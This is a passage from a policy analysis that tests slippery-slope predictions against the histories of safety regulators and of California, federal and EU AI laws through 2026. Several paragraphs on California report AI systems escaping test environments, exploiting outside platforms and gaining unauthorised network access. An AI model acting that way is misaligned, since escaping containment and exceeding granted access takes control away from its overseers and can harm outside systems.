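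Defenders of A can select cases too, and often quote the most ridiculous failed predictions, such as the Tennessee court's fear that recognising an interracial marriage would lead to harems. A fairer method is to list every place that took the first step, and only then check what happened next in each. One can do this with the 40 states that allowed medical cannabis.

### From looser laws to new state powers

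Euthanasia and drug reforms are imperfect guides to AI safety powers, because they mostly relax a prohibition instead of giving officials a new power. Patients and cannabis companies also campaign in public for wider access, while an official who wants to use a licensing power against a critic has good reason to keep quiet. Researchers can estimate euthanasia deaths from a sample of death certificates, but no survey would reveal how often a company had softened its model's political answers to get a licence sooner. Oregon's voters could see drug use on the street and demand a reversal, but voters could not see a company changing its model's answers in this way.

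For these reasons, the good record on ending life without a request offers little reassurance about the political abuse of AI powers. The widening of eligibility is more relevant, because it shows how a vague legal standard can become broader without a new vote. Dutch committees reinterpreted "unbearable" suffering over two decades, and later officials could do the same with an "imminent" risk from an AI model. Gun control is the closest parallel of the three, because registers and lists of prohibited weapons are state powers. Canada's experience suggests that legislators should worry at least as much about who can add items to a list as about who keeps the records.

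The table rates how well the evidence supports a causal link between each first step and the predicted outcome.

| Prediction | Outcome | Evidence that A caused B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal euthanasia will increase the ending of life without a request | The rate fell in the Netherlands after 1990 and stayed level in Flanders after its 2002 law | Moderate evidence against a large effect; no Dutch figures from before 1984 |
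| Legal euthanasia will lead to wider eligibility | Happened in the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada; Oregon kept its terminal-illness rule | Moderate, and stronger where the standard was vague or a court had declared a broad right |
| Gun registration will lead to confiscation | Happened in Britain, Australia and New York City, but also in Canada and New Zealand without full registers | Weak for the decision to ban; strong for easier enforcement, especially in New York |
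| Medical cannabis will lead to recreational cannabis | Happened in 24 of 40 US states by the end of 2025 | Weak to moderate, because public opinion changed at the same time |
| Decriminalising drug possession will lead to legal sales | Has not happened in Portugal; Oregon made possession a crime again | Little evidence of a slope, from only two cases |

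## Which safety regulators kept to their original mandates?

A fair count of slippery slopes must also include regulators whose powers stayed the same or shrank. Four candidates are the US transport accident investigators, the US committee on genetic engineering, Britain's fertility regulator, and a US programme for securing chemical plants. All four took on new tasks at some point, but two later lost most of their power.

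### Accident investigators who cannot regulate

Congress created the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) in 1967 to find out why transport accidents happen and to recommend improvements. The board began as part of the Department of Transportation, but Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because the department writes safety rules and an investigation might find those rules at fault. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* counts more than 15,500 recommendations. Recipients carried out 82% of the roughly 12,700 that the board has closed.

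The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot order anyone to follow its advice. The U.S. Code (2011) headings for the board include enforcement and penalties, but those provisions mostly protect its investigations. In 1996 Congress asked the board to coordinate federal help for the families of air-crash victims, and the board later extended this work to other kinds of transport. This added to its original duties, but the new work would be hard to use against a critic.

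The board never became a regulator partly because the Federal Aviation Administration and similar agencies already filled that role. Congress could act on a crash report without giving the investigators any more power. The board's independence has not kept politics out entirely. President Trump removed its vice chair, Alvin Brown, in May 2025, before Brown's term ended, though this did not change the board's powers.

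### A DNA committee that lost its veto

In 1974 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of America's medical research, set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee to deal with the risks of splicing genes. Its 1976 guidelines told laboratories how to contain their experiments. The guidelines were conditions of NIH funding, not law, but losing that funding was a serious penalty. NIH barred one researcher from its grants because he had avoided the committee by testing gene transfer on patients in Italy and Israel. Members of Congress proposed replacing the guidelines with regulations and extending them to private research, but no such bill passed.

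The committee's work grew anyway, from laboratory accidents to experiments on patients. After a presidential commission asked for more ethical oversight in 1982, NIH created a subcommittee on human gene therapy, which wrote more than 100 questions for researchers to answer. The full committee approved its first human study in 1988.

The mandate of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) committee that approved gene therapy trials later shrank. The Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014) describes how similar applications accumulated in the early 1990s while the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was reviewing the same trials. In 1996 NIH proposed to abolish the committee. Members of the public objected, so NIH kept it but ended its power to approve trials. NIH responded to the 1999 death of Jesse Gelsinger, a volunteer in a gene therapy trial, by moving the committee's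 reviews earlier and agreeing with the FDA on better reporting of side effects, but it did not restore the committee's approval power.

In 2019, NIH stopped requiring researchers to submit any gene therapy trials to it. It also renamed its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, which now advises on emerging biotechnology in general, a role NIH described as "closer to its original mandate".

Researchers needed the FDA's permission throughout. The committee's history is therefore good evidence that officials will give up a power that duplicates someone else's, but much weaker evidence that a government will give up its only control. The public also lost the chance to hear trials debated, because the committee had discussed them in open meetings and the FDA reviews them in private.

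### Britain's 14-day rule

The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is more powerful than either American body. Under a 1990 Act it licenses fertility clinics and embryo research in Britain, and doing such research without a licence is a crime. The Act also bans growing a human embryo for more than 14 days. Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose 1984 report proposed the rule, wanted a limit that was easy to enforce. BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026) quotes her remark that "everyone can count up to 14". Parliament revised the Act in 2008, extending it to embryos that mix human and animal material, but kept the 14-day limit.

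The HFEA itself has since recommended extending the embryo research limit so that researchers could apply, case by case, to grow embryos for up to 28 days, according to BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*. Only Parliament can make that change, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent ethics body, was still reviewing the rule in June 2026. The HFEA also welcomed a government decision to raise the storage limit for frozen eggs, sperm and embryos from 10 years to a maximum of 55.

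Whether this is a slippery slope depends on what the objector fears. Someone who opposes experiments on embryos may see the extension to 28 days as the bad outcome that the 1990 Act made likely. The campaign group Right To Life UK accuses the HFEA of ignoring overwhelming opposition in its consultation, but the group had given its supporters an online tool for sending in responses, so the replies are a poor guide to public opinion. Someone who fears overbearing regulators would find the case more reassuring, because the HFEA asked to forbid less. But the proposal would also replace a fixed ban on experiments in the second fortnight with the HFEA's own judgement.

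Officials can misuse their powers even when their mandate stays the same. In January 2007 the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority searched two London clinics run by Mohamed Taranissi, a fertility doctor who had clashed with it. The High Court later ruled that the regulator had obtained the warrants unlawfully.

### A chemical-security programme that expired

The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards are the clearest example of retreat. The Department of Homeland Security began this programme in 2007, under a law with an expiry date. Officials classed about 3,200 of America's chemical sites as high-risk and required each to write a security plan that met 18 standards, covering everything from fences to computer systems. Inspectors could order a site to correct any failings.

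The programme grew for most of its life. In 2015 it began checking workers and visitors against the government's terrorist watchlist, and by July 2023 it was continuously vetting about 500,000 people and preparing stricter standards. The vetting and the stricter standards were escalation, since both served the original aim of keeping dangerous chemicals from terrorists.

Congress had already extended the programme four times, as Homeland Security Today's *Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards Program Expires as Senate Leaves for Summer Recess* reported. In July 2023 the House voted 409–1 for another two years, but Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in the Senate just before the summer recess, and the authority lapsed on 28 July. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) quotes Paul objecting to the programme itself, which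 he said burdened businesses and duplicated the work of other agencies.

Kelly Murray (2023), who ran the programme, gave the government's case for renewal in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty*. Murray wrote that more than a third of the programme's 160 or so monthly inspections had found security gaps, and that its vetting had identified more than 10 people with possible ties to terrorism. Since that is only a little over one person a year, Murray's claim that the vetting would probably have found another in the first four months after the lapse looks overstated.

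Three years later the programme had not returned. According to GAO's *Chemical Security*, a September 2026 report by Congress's auditors, the number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in one year, during wider job cuts. The agency no longer kept its old inspection data in a form that the auditors could readily review. The lapsed programme has therefore left less for a cost-lowering slope to build on. The retreat may not be complete, though, because officials told the auditors that they were exploring whether a more general law might let them vet workers for security risks again.

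### Inspectors whose powers grew

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Until the 1990s its inspectors checked too little rather than too much. They concentrated on material that governments had declared, and missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq.

The IAEA responded in two stages. In 1995 it started using measures that it believed its existing agreements allowed, such as more unannounced inspections and environmental sampling, which can reveal traces of undeclared work. It needed new legal authority for broader access, "from mines to nuclear waste" in the words of the IAEA's *Additional Protocol*. The agency's board approved a model text in 1997, but each country had to accept it separately. By March 2023 it was in force in 141 countries. Some governments had worried about their secrets, so the protocol requires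 the board to periodically review how the agency protects sensitive information (IAEA Bulletin, 1997).

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gained a new function more quickly. Its inspectors could report that someone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but they had no mandate to name the attacker. A joint body with the United Nations identified attackers until Russia blocked its renewal in November 2017 (Sanders-Zakre, *OPCW Granted Mandate to Place Blame*, 2018). In June 2018, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the task to the organisation's own staff. The decision, *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (OPCW, 2018), also let any member investigating an attack on its own territory ask for help identifying those responsible. By July 2020, the inspectors had found reasonable grounds to blame Syrian government forces for several attacks (The Trench,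 *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*, 2020).

Russia, Syria's ally, argued that letting the OPCW name attackers required an amendment to the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russia's Position on Entrusting the OPCW with Attributive Functions* (2018) called the vote "a very dangerous precedent". The procedure mattered because a single country's vote against an amendment defeats it, while an ordinary decision needs only two-thirds of those voting. McLeish notes in *Chemical weapons* that supporters of the decision thought naming attackers was already within the treaty's scope. That is a reasonable reading of a treaty that bans the use of these weapons, but it allowed the majority to add an important function by the easier route.

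Both changes were escalation, since finding hidden nuclear work and naming the users of chemical weapons serve the inspectorates' original purposes. The changes also fit the enforcement-need pattern, because Iraq's evasion and the unpunished attacks in Syria created the demand for stronger powers.

The UN Special Commission, which searched for banned weapons in Iraq during the 1990s, is an example of an inspectorate whose work was repurposed. Arms Control Today's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* describes press reports that American intelligence services had secretly rigged the commission's equipment to listen to Iraqi military communications. According to other reports covered by Arms Control Today, information from the inspections helped the United States choose targets when it attacked Iraq in December 1998. A government with access to the inspectors' work used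 it for another purpose, without anyone widening the commission's mandate. A UN panel later recommended hiring UN employees as inspectors wherever possible, instead of borrowing experts from governments.

### What explains the difference?

The table compares the six bodies that this section follows through changes in their powers.

| Body | Power to punish | Records about individuals | How it could gain powers | What happened |
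|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB | Very little | Few | Act of Congress | Gained duties but no power to regulate |
| NIH committee | Loss of funding | Few | Decision by NIH | Grew, then lost its veto |
| HFEA | Licences, backed by criminal law | Many | Mainly Act of Parliament | Wider scope, but the 14-day limit held |
| Chemical-security programme | Orders and fines | Many | Act of Congress or new regulations | Grew, then lapsed |
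| IAEA | None of its own | Few | Consent of each country | Grew |
| OPCW | None of its own | Few | Two-thirds vote | Grew |

Denying a regulator the power to punish does not seem to keep its mandate stable. Neither international inspectorate can fine or imprison anyone, yet both gained important powers. The HFEA, which can close a clinic, has worked under the same 14-day limit for over 35 years. Governments may even be more willing to expand the powers of a body that cannot punish them directly, though such a body can also do less damage if its mandate grows.

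Whether a regulator keeps records about individuals doesn't explain much either. The chemical programme held hundreds of thousands of names when it lapsed, and the HFEA keeps a register of fertility treatments. Such records mainly increase the harm an abusive official could do.

A technical subject isn't enough to keep a regulator to its original mandate either, since few subjects are more technical than nuclear accounting, and that mandate still expanded. The 14-day rule probably lasted because anyone can check the number and only Parliament can change it. Requiring a formal amendment makes expansion slower and more visible, but as the Additional Protocol shows, it won't stop an expansion that most of the voters want.

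Organised opponents mattered most when the procedure gave them a veto. Twenty-four countries opposed the OPCW decision but could not stop it. One senator was able to block a quick vote on the chemical programme, which then expired even though all but one of the voting House members wanted to keep it. An expiry date applies to useful powers as well as dangerous ones.

The NTSB and the NIH committee may have kept to their original mandates mainly because each already had a stronger regulator alongside it. The government could therefore respond to a plane crash or a death in a clinical trial without giving either body more power.

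These are guesses from a small, hand-picked sample. Four of the six cases were chosen because they looked like examples of restraint, so they can show that restraint is possible but not how common it is.

### Studies of many agencies

Larger studies suggest that American regulators overreach less than the famous examples imply. Yackee and Yackee (2019) linked federal statutes to agencies' rules over forty years and found that agencies issued binding rules under only some of the authority Congress gave them. Peterson and Napolio examined rulemaking since 1946, when Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act, and argue that complaints about pervasive regulation rest on unrepresentative stories.

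*RegAuthorities* (Ampaabeng, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022) introduces a database that links regulations to the statutes behind them, and points out that agencies can write new rules under old laws as conditions change. An agency might therefore look restrained for decades and then find a new use for a vague clause.

All three projects study rules rather than mandates. An agency can issue hundreds of rules within its original mandate, or take on a new task without issuing any. To measure how often mandates grow, researchers would need to list every safety body founded in a given period, including those that no longer exist, and record each change to its powers and purpose. They would need to look for misuse separately.

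### How an AI testing body compares

A body that tests AI models could have some of the same limits. Congress could let it publish findings but not block a release, as with the NTSB. It would need few records about individuals, because it would examine models, not their users. A law could also list the dangers it may test for, such as help with biological weapons, and require a new vote to add to the list. Such a list would be less exact than counting to 14, but an official would find it hard to add political opinions unnoticed.

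The testers would have no long-established regulator working alongside them. If they reported that a model was dangerous and nobody could stop its release, Congress would have an obvious reason to create a power to block it. The FRONTIER Act would create that power from the start and give it to the department that would run the rest of the system. Congress separated accident investigators from the Department of Transportation to avoid a similar conflict of interest.

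AI testers' work would be easier to abuse because they would often do it before a release, when delay is costly. The NTSB usually arrives after a crash, so a slow investigation does not keep a new aircraft off the market. AI testers would also have to keep unreleased models secret and might use classified tests, so outsiders could not follow their reasoning as they could at the NIH committee's meetings.

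The biggest difference is how widely people use AI. The cause of a train crash rarely has much to do with an election, but the same AI model may draft campaign speeches, screen job applicants and look for weaknesses in military software. This gives officials many more reasons to use a tester's access for other purposes. Britain's AI Security Institute said in February 2025 that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That policy usefully narrows its work, but ministers could reverse it without asking Parliament.

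The Iraq case suggests a further precaution about staff lent by intelligence agencies. These agencies have good reason to want early access to powerful models, and they employ many of the people best qualified to test them. Staff they lend to a testing body could pass on what they learn about a company's security or customers, even though the body's mandate covers only safety.

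## What happened to slippery-slope predictions about frontier AI laws?

Politicians have fought over frontier AI laws since 2023, so we can now compare some early slippery-slope predictions with what followed. The most detailed prediction concerned a California bill that never became law.

### Ball's prediction about the Frontier Model Division

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required developers of frontier models to write safety plans, build in a way to shut their models down, and undergo outside audits. According to the California State Assembly, the bill would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm and created a new state agency, which in early drafts from 2024 was the Frontier Model Division.

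Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later advised the Trump White House, argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that such an agency would eventually regulate much more than catastrophes. He assumed that within 10 to 20 years AI would threaten the interests of influential groups such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, and that regulators give in to pressure from such groups.

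In Ball's example, the expected catastrophes don't arrive. The Division has no power to approve models, so its staff file safety certificates and look for ways to prove their own value. Meanwhile, parents start using AI to teach their children at home, public schools lose pupils, and the teachers' unions demand action. The Division has no authority over schools, but it oversees the models replacing them. Its officials reopen a company's certificate, decide the safety assurances were inadequate, and issue a subpoena or sue. Grateful legislators then give the Division more staff and wider powers.

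The Division could also have changed the computing-power threshold at which a fine-tuned model (an existing model given extra training) came under its control. Ball saw nothing to stop it from setting the threshold low enough to cover almost every model used in education or legal services.

This story begins with repurposing and ends with escalation. It is partly a cost-lowering slope, because the Division would already have experts and legal tools when the unions asked for help. Its weakest step is the lawsuit, since a judge would have to agree that a certificate about weapons and cyberattacks was defective. But a company might make concessions just to end the investigation.

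A commenter on Hyperdimensional replied that slippery slopes "can often slip both ways", arguing that the technology industry has political influence and could keep the Division idle through lobbying, donations and threats to leave California. Ball answered that leaving wouldn't help, because the bill covered anyone who distributed a model in the state. He agreed that the companies might capture the Division, especially since they would pay for its staff.

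Much like Winter and Bullock, another reader thought a small law might prevent a broader one passed in a panic. Ball preferred cheaper precautions than a permanent agency. He also expected some agency to get new powers anyway if catastrophic risks appeared. His slippery-slope argument was therefore mainly about a future without serious accidents, where SB 1047 would have made the most difference.

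In August 2024, after companies including Anthropic asked for changes, legislators removed the Division from the bill and left only a nine-member board. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill the next month, objecting that a law based on a model's size could miss smaller models that were just as dangerous. Ball's prediction therefore remains untested. Even if the Division had existed, the safety incidents of 2026 would have given it plenty of the work it was meant to do.

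### From transparency to shutdown orders in California

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report on regulating frontier models. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, used that report to expand a milder bill, SB 53, in July 2025 (*Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* called SB 53 "watered-down", and Winshell's *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (2025) reported that it was weaker still after more lobbying. Newsom signed it in September 2025. The law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and protect whistleblowers, but they don't need permission to release a model.

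Commentators disagreed about what this would lead to. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* praised the disclosures as "information infrastructure" for future policy, which is also how a cost-lowering slope would begin. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law for avoiding rigid technical requirements and approval before release. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants stricter rules, complained in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a company could discover a catastrophic risk in its own model and have no duty under SB 53 to reduce it.

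Stronger proposals came within a year of the law taking effect on 1 January 2026. In September, after several incidents in which AI systems went out of control, Newsom ordered new safety plans that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). His administration published its recommendations on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout a model's development and use, and be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

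Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with the legislature on these recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *Policy can still work on short timelines*, 2026). Legislators acted sooner, introducing a package on 7 December that included a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). Another bill would extend the state's AI rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

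The prediction that demands for stronger rules would follow transparency rules was therefore right, though most of those demands are still only proposals. By November, Newsom had signed two further laws, one creating a framework for organisations that verify the safety of AI systems and the other a state register of AI auditors.

SB 53 probably did little to create these demands. Shutdown capabilities and outside audits were already in SB 1047, so their supporters wanted them before SB 53 existed. The governor's office pointed to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped their test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The state's public summaries of SB 53 reports could not have alarmed voters because they don't begin until 2027, although officials could read the reports themselves.

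Congress is a rough comparison because it had passed no similar transparency law, and demands for stronger powers grew there too. They included the AI Kill Switch Act and Representative Ro Khanna's plan to ban self-improving AI, with criminal penalties, until federal safeguards exist (Stan, 2026, *'Civilizational extinction risk'*).

SB 53 did make some of the next steps easier to administer. State officials wrote the November plans in consultation with the Office of Emergency Services, which already received the incident reports. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that a December bill would limit the share of computing power the five fastest-moving companies could use for self-improvement. The same office, which began by collecting reports, would review and adjust the limits every three months, and so help decide how fast companies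 could improve their models.

The role of California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also resembles part of Ball's story. In November 2025, *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported that Bonta's office planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to enforce the new laws. A year later, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announced a lawsuit accusing OpenAI of endangering the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also sponsored the bill to limit self-improvement.

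Like the official in Ball's example, Bonta had new laws to enforce and sought specialist staff, then wider powers. But he was responding to safety failures rather than to a teachers' union. According to Focal News, OpenAI had acknowledged 79 incidents of access to outside networks or loss of control, besides those that prompted the lawsuit. Ball had suggested leaving narrow interventions to the attorney general. California's plans would be an escalation, but they offer little support for Ball's fear that AI safety officials would be drawn into disputes about schools.

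SB 53 also drew opposition. Axios' *Inside California's upcoming year in AI* (2026) describes how the law came up in federal fights over preemption, which is when a national law overrides state laws. A first step can help opponents of the second, as in Volokh's example of gun registration energising gun-rights groups.

New York's RAISE Act is too new to test the same prediction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so officials have no reports or experience from enforcing it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes the RAISE Act's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, which is also in the FRONTIER Act. State laws may therefore give Congress wording to copy before anyone has had to comply with them.

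### Reversals in Washington and Brussels

President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act to make companies report large training runs. Conservative critics objected that Congress had meant the Act for emergencies. This objection suggests two possible slopes, that reporting might lead to licensing and that a president who had used the Act on AI companies once might find it easier to do so again.

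The first prediction did not come true. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required quarterly reports. The reporting duty rested on an earlier president's executive order, so it was easy for President Trump to remove. After he revoked the order, the department abandoned the unfinished rule. Executive Order 14409 later set up a voluntary review of models, but compulsory reporting did not resume.

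The second prediction has less support than it first appears to. In February 2026, during the dispute that led to Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. Biden had used a section of the Act that lets the government demand information. Forcing a company to supply a product would have required other powers, such as those that put government orders ahead of other customers'. The Pentagon had used those powers for decades, and Trump had used them in 2020 to obtain ventilators.

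No court had ruled on Biden's use of the Act, so it gave Hegseth no legal precedent. Trump had also revoked the order, which makes it an unlikely model for his administration. The order may have made treating AI as a matter of defence production seem more natural, but it probably did very little to make the threat more likely. Hegseth did not carry out the threat and turned to procurement laws instead.

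Opponents of the European Union's AI Act mostly objected to the Act itself. In June 2023, for example, more than 150 executives signed an open letter warning that the draft would damage Europe's competitiveness. A slippery-slope objector would add that EU rules only get stricter once adopted. The drafting gave some reason to think so, because the original 2021 proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them after ChatGPT appeared.

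In July 2026, though, the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the same amendment added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people. The delay contradicts the claim that the EU's rules only get stricter, but it is weaker evidence than a repeal would be, because the postponed duties are still due to apply.

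### The autumn 2026 fight over federal law

In October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes a narrow power to block models. The Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that a model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk, using the same casualty and damage thresholds as the FRONTIER Act. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

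David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, warned that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The draft classed models trained with more than 10^25 operations as frontier models, which is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold.

Sacks's prediction is plausible if computing keeps getting cheaper while the threshold stays the same. At the prices Sastry and colleagues used, a training run of 10^25 operations would cost at least $10 million. Suppose, for illustration, that the price halves every two and a half years. After five years, a $10 million run would cost:

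$10 million × 0.5 × 0.5 = $2.5 million

Many start-ups could afford that. But most start-ups build on other companies' models, so "most of Silicon Valley" is probably an exaggeration unless the law also counts the computing power used to train the original model.

Sacks's warning could prove right even if no later official abused or extended the law, so it is closer to an objection to the bill's own terms than to a slippery-slope argument. Congress could answer it by changing those terms. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would let officials raise the threshold, though they would still have to choose to do so.

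Safety advocates, by contrast, thought the draft was too weak. It set no licensing standards for the firms that would evaluate models, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI said these firms would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". These critics feared that a weak national law would prevent stronger state laws and make dangerous models harder to stop. Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

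Some of what angered the advocates would reassure people who fear political abuse. If a government had to go to court first and no other official could issue an order, delaying a critic's product launch would be harder. The same requirements could delay action against a model that really was dangerous.

The FRONTIER Act changed during the same fight. An early draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes the July bill as drawn from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The July bill's sponsors still wanted uniform national standards to avoid what they called a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules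 for advanced AI* (2026). In November, Hashim and colleagues reported that Trahan had released an updated version that set a federal floor, so states could impose stricter rules, and added self-improving AI as a category of catastrophic risk.

The bill's list of dangers grew within four months, which suggests that a list of risks in a statute may not stay fixed for long when the technology changes quickly. This was not a slippery slope, though, because the first version never became law and so gave nobody new powers to build on. For someone worried about further powers, the federal floor may matter more than the longer list, because it would leave California free to adopt its plans.

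### Regulatory capture is a different charge

In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture, in which a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Some people who worry about AI disasters have since made a similar charge. In November 2026, the AI-risk researcher Nate Soares and others signed a statement, quoted by Hashim and colleagues, that Anthropic had "lobbied for self-serving regulation".

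This objection is to the law itself, for example that it imposes costs a large company can afford and a start-up can't. The useful evidence is who influenced the law and who gains from it. Anthropic's draft could deserve criticism as both too strict and too lenient, since a low threshold would burden smaller rivals and lenient evaluators would require little of Anthropic. But a company can benefit from a law that also protects the public, so evidence of self-interest doesn't show that a bill is bad.

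Regulatory capture can even prevent the slippery slope that an objector fears. If AI companies had controlled the Frontier Model Division, it would probably have left their teaching products alone. Ball's prediction about schools would then have been wrong, but he would still have disliked the result.

The table gives the position of each prediction in early December 2026.

| Prediction | Expected mechanism | Result so far | Reason |
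|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's Frontier Model Division would be drawn into unrelated political crises | Pressure from interest groups, and staff seeking a larger role | Untested | Legislators removed the Division, and Newsom vetoed the bill |
| Industry pressure would restrain California's regulators | Lobbying and threats to leave | Borne out in 2024 and 2025 | SB 1047 failed and lobbying weakened SB 53, but much stronger plans followed in 2026 |
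| SB 53's transparency duties would lead to stronger powers | Cheaper administration | Partly borne out | Stronger proposals followed, but mainly because of safety incidents |
| The RAISE Act would do the same in New York | Cheaper administration | Untested | It takes effect in January 2027 |
| Reports under Biden's 2023 order would lead to licensing | Cheaper administration | Contradicted | Trump revoked the order, and the Commerce Department abandoned its rule |
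| Biden's use of the Defense Production Act would lead to harsher uses against AI companies | Precedent | Mostly contradicted | Hegseth threatened to use different powers under the Act but did not do so |
| The EU's AI rules would only get stricter | Gradual additions | Contradicted | The EU postponed its high-risk duties, though it also added a new ban |
| Anthropic's draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley | A fixed threshold and cheaper computing | Untested | Congress has not passed it |
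| Anthropic's draft would prevent stronger state laws | Federal preemption | Untested | Congress has not passed it, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording |

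## Did voluntary US model review become compulsory in 2026?

Review became compulsory for Anthropic for 18 days in June, but under an older export-control law rather than the executive order that had just set up voluntary review. The government only requested review from OpenAI, although refusing would have been risky. Since August it has been harder to tell whether review is compulsory, because the White House has finished its rules for reviewing frontier models but has not published them.

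### A prediction from May

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It let only selected companies and agencies use the model, so that they could fix their own systems first. Around 1 May, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, says this was apparently because officials feared that Mythos would fall into the wrong hands and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve more customers as well as the government.

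No law required Anthropic to agree, but the company was already fighting the Pentagon's designation of it as a supply-chain risk and had reason not to make relations worse. Dean Ball, who had made the prediction about California's Frontier Model Division, called the arrangement "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

The administration was meanwhile drafting an executive order. Tech Policy Press reported that some officials had publicly compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", but the draft made review voluntary. President Trump was due to sign it on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start. In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe a call that morning in which David Sacks reportedly told Trump that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, meaning that developers would need government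 approval in practice even though no law required a licence.

Sacks made a slippery-slope argument with a clear first step (A) and a fairly clear feared outcome (B) before either had happened. Frazier and Rozenshtein instead predicted that abandoning the order would leave officials without a settled procedure, so the White House would improvise under pressure and overreach when a serious AI cyber threat arrived.

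### What the order promised

Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), called for classified tests of models' cyber abilities and had the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered frontier models". It also gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework. Under this framework, developers could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom the developer and the government would select together.

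The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks secured the shorter period and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory.

Section 3(c), which provides that nothing "in this section" authorises a mandatory licensing or approval requirement for new models, was meant to reassure people who feared licensing. But it only stops officials from citing section 3 as the source of a licensing power. Section 5 preserves whatever authority other laws already give to agencies, and adds that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out that the administration could not lawfully have created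 a licensing system without a statute, so it gave up very little by including the disclaimer.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June. They share the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners for defensive work.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including people inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company could not check its users' nationality at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone. The European Union had secured an offer of access to Mythos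 after weeks of negotiation but lost it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

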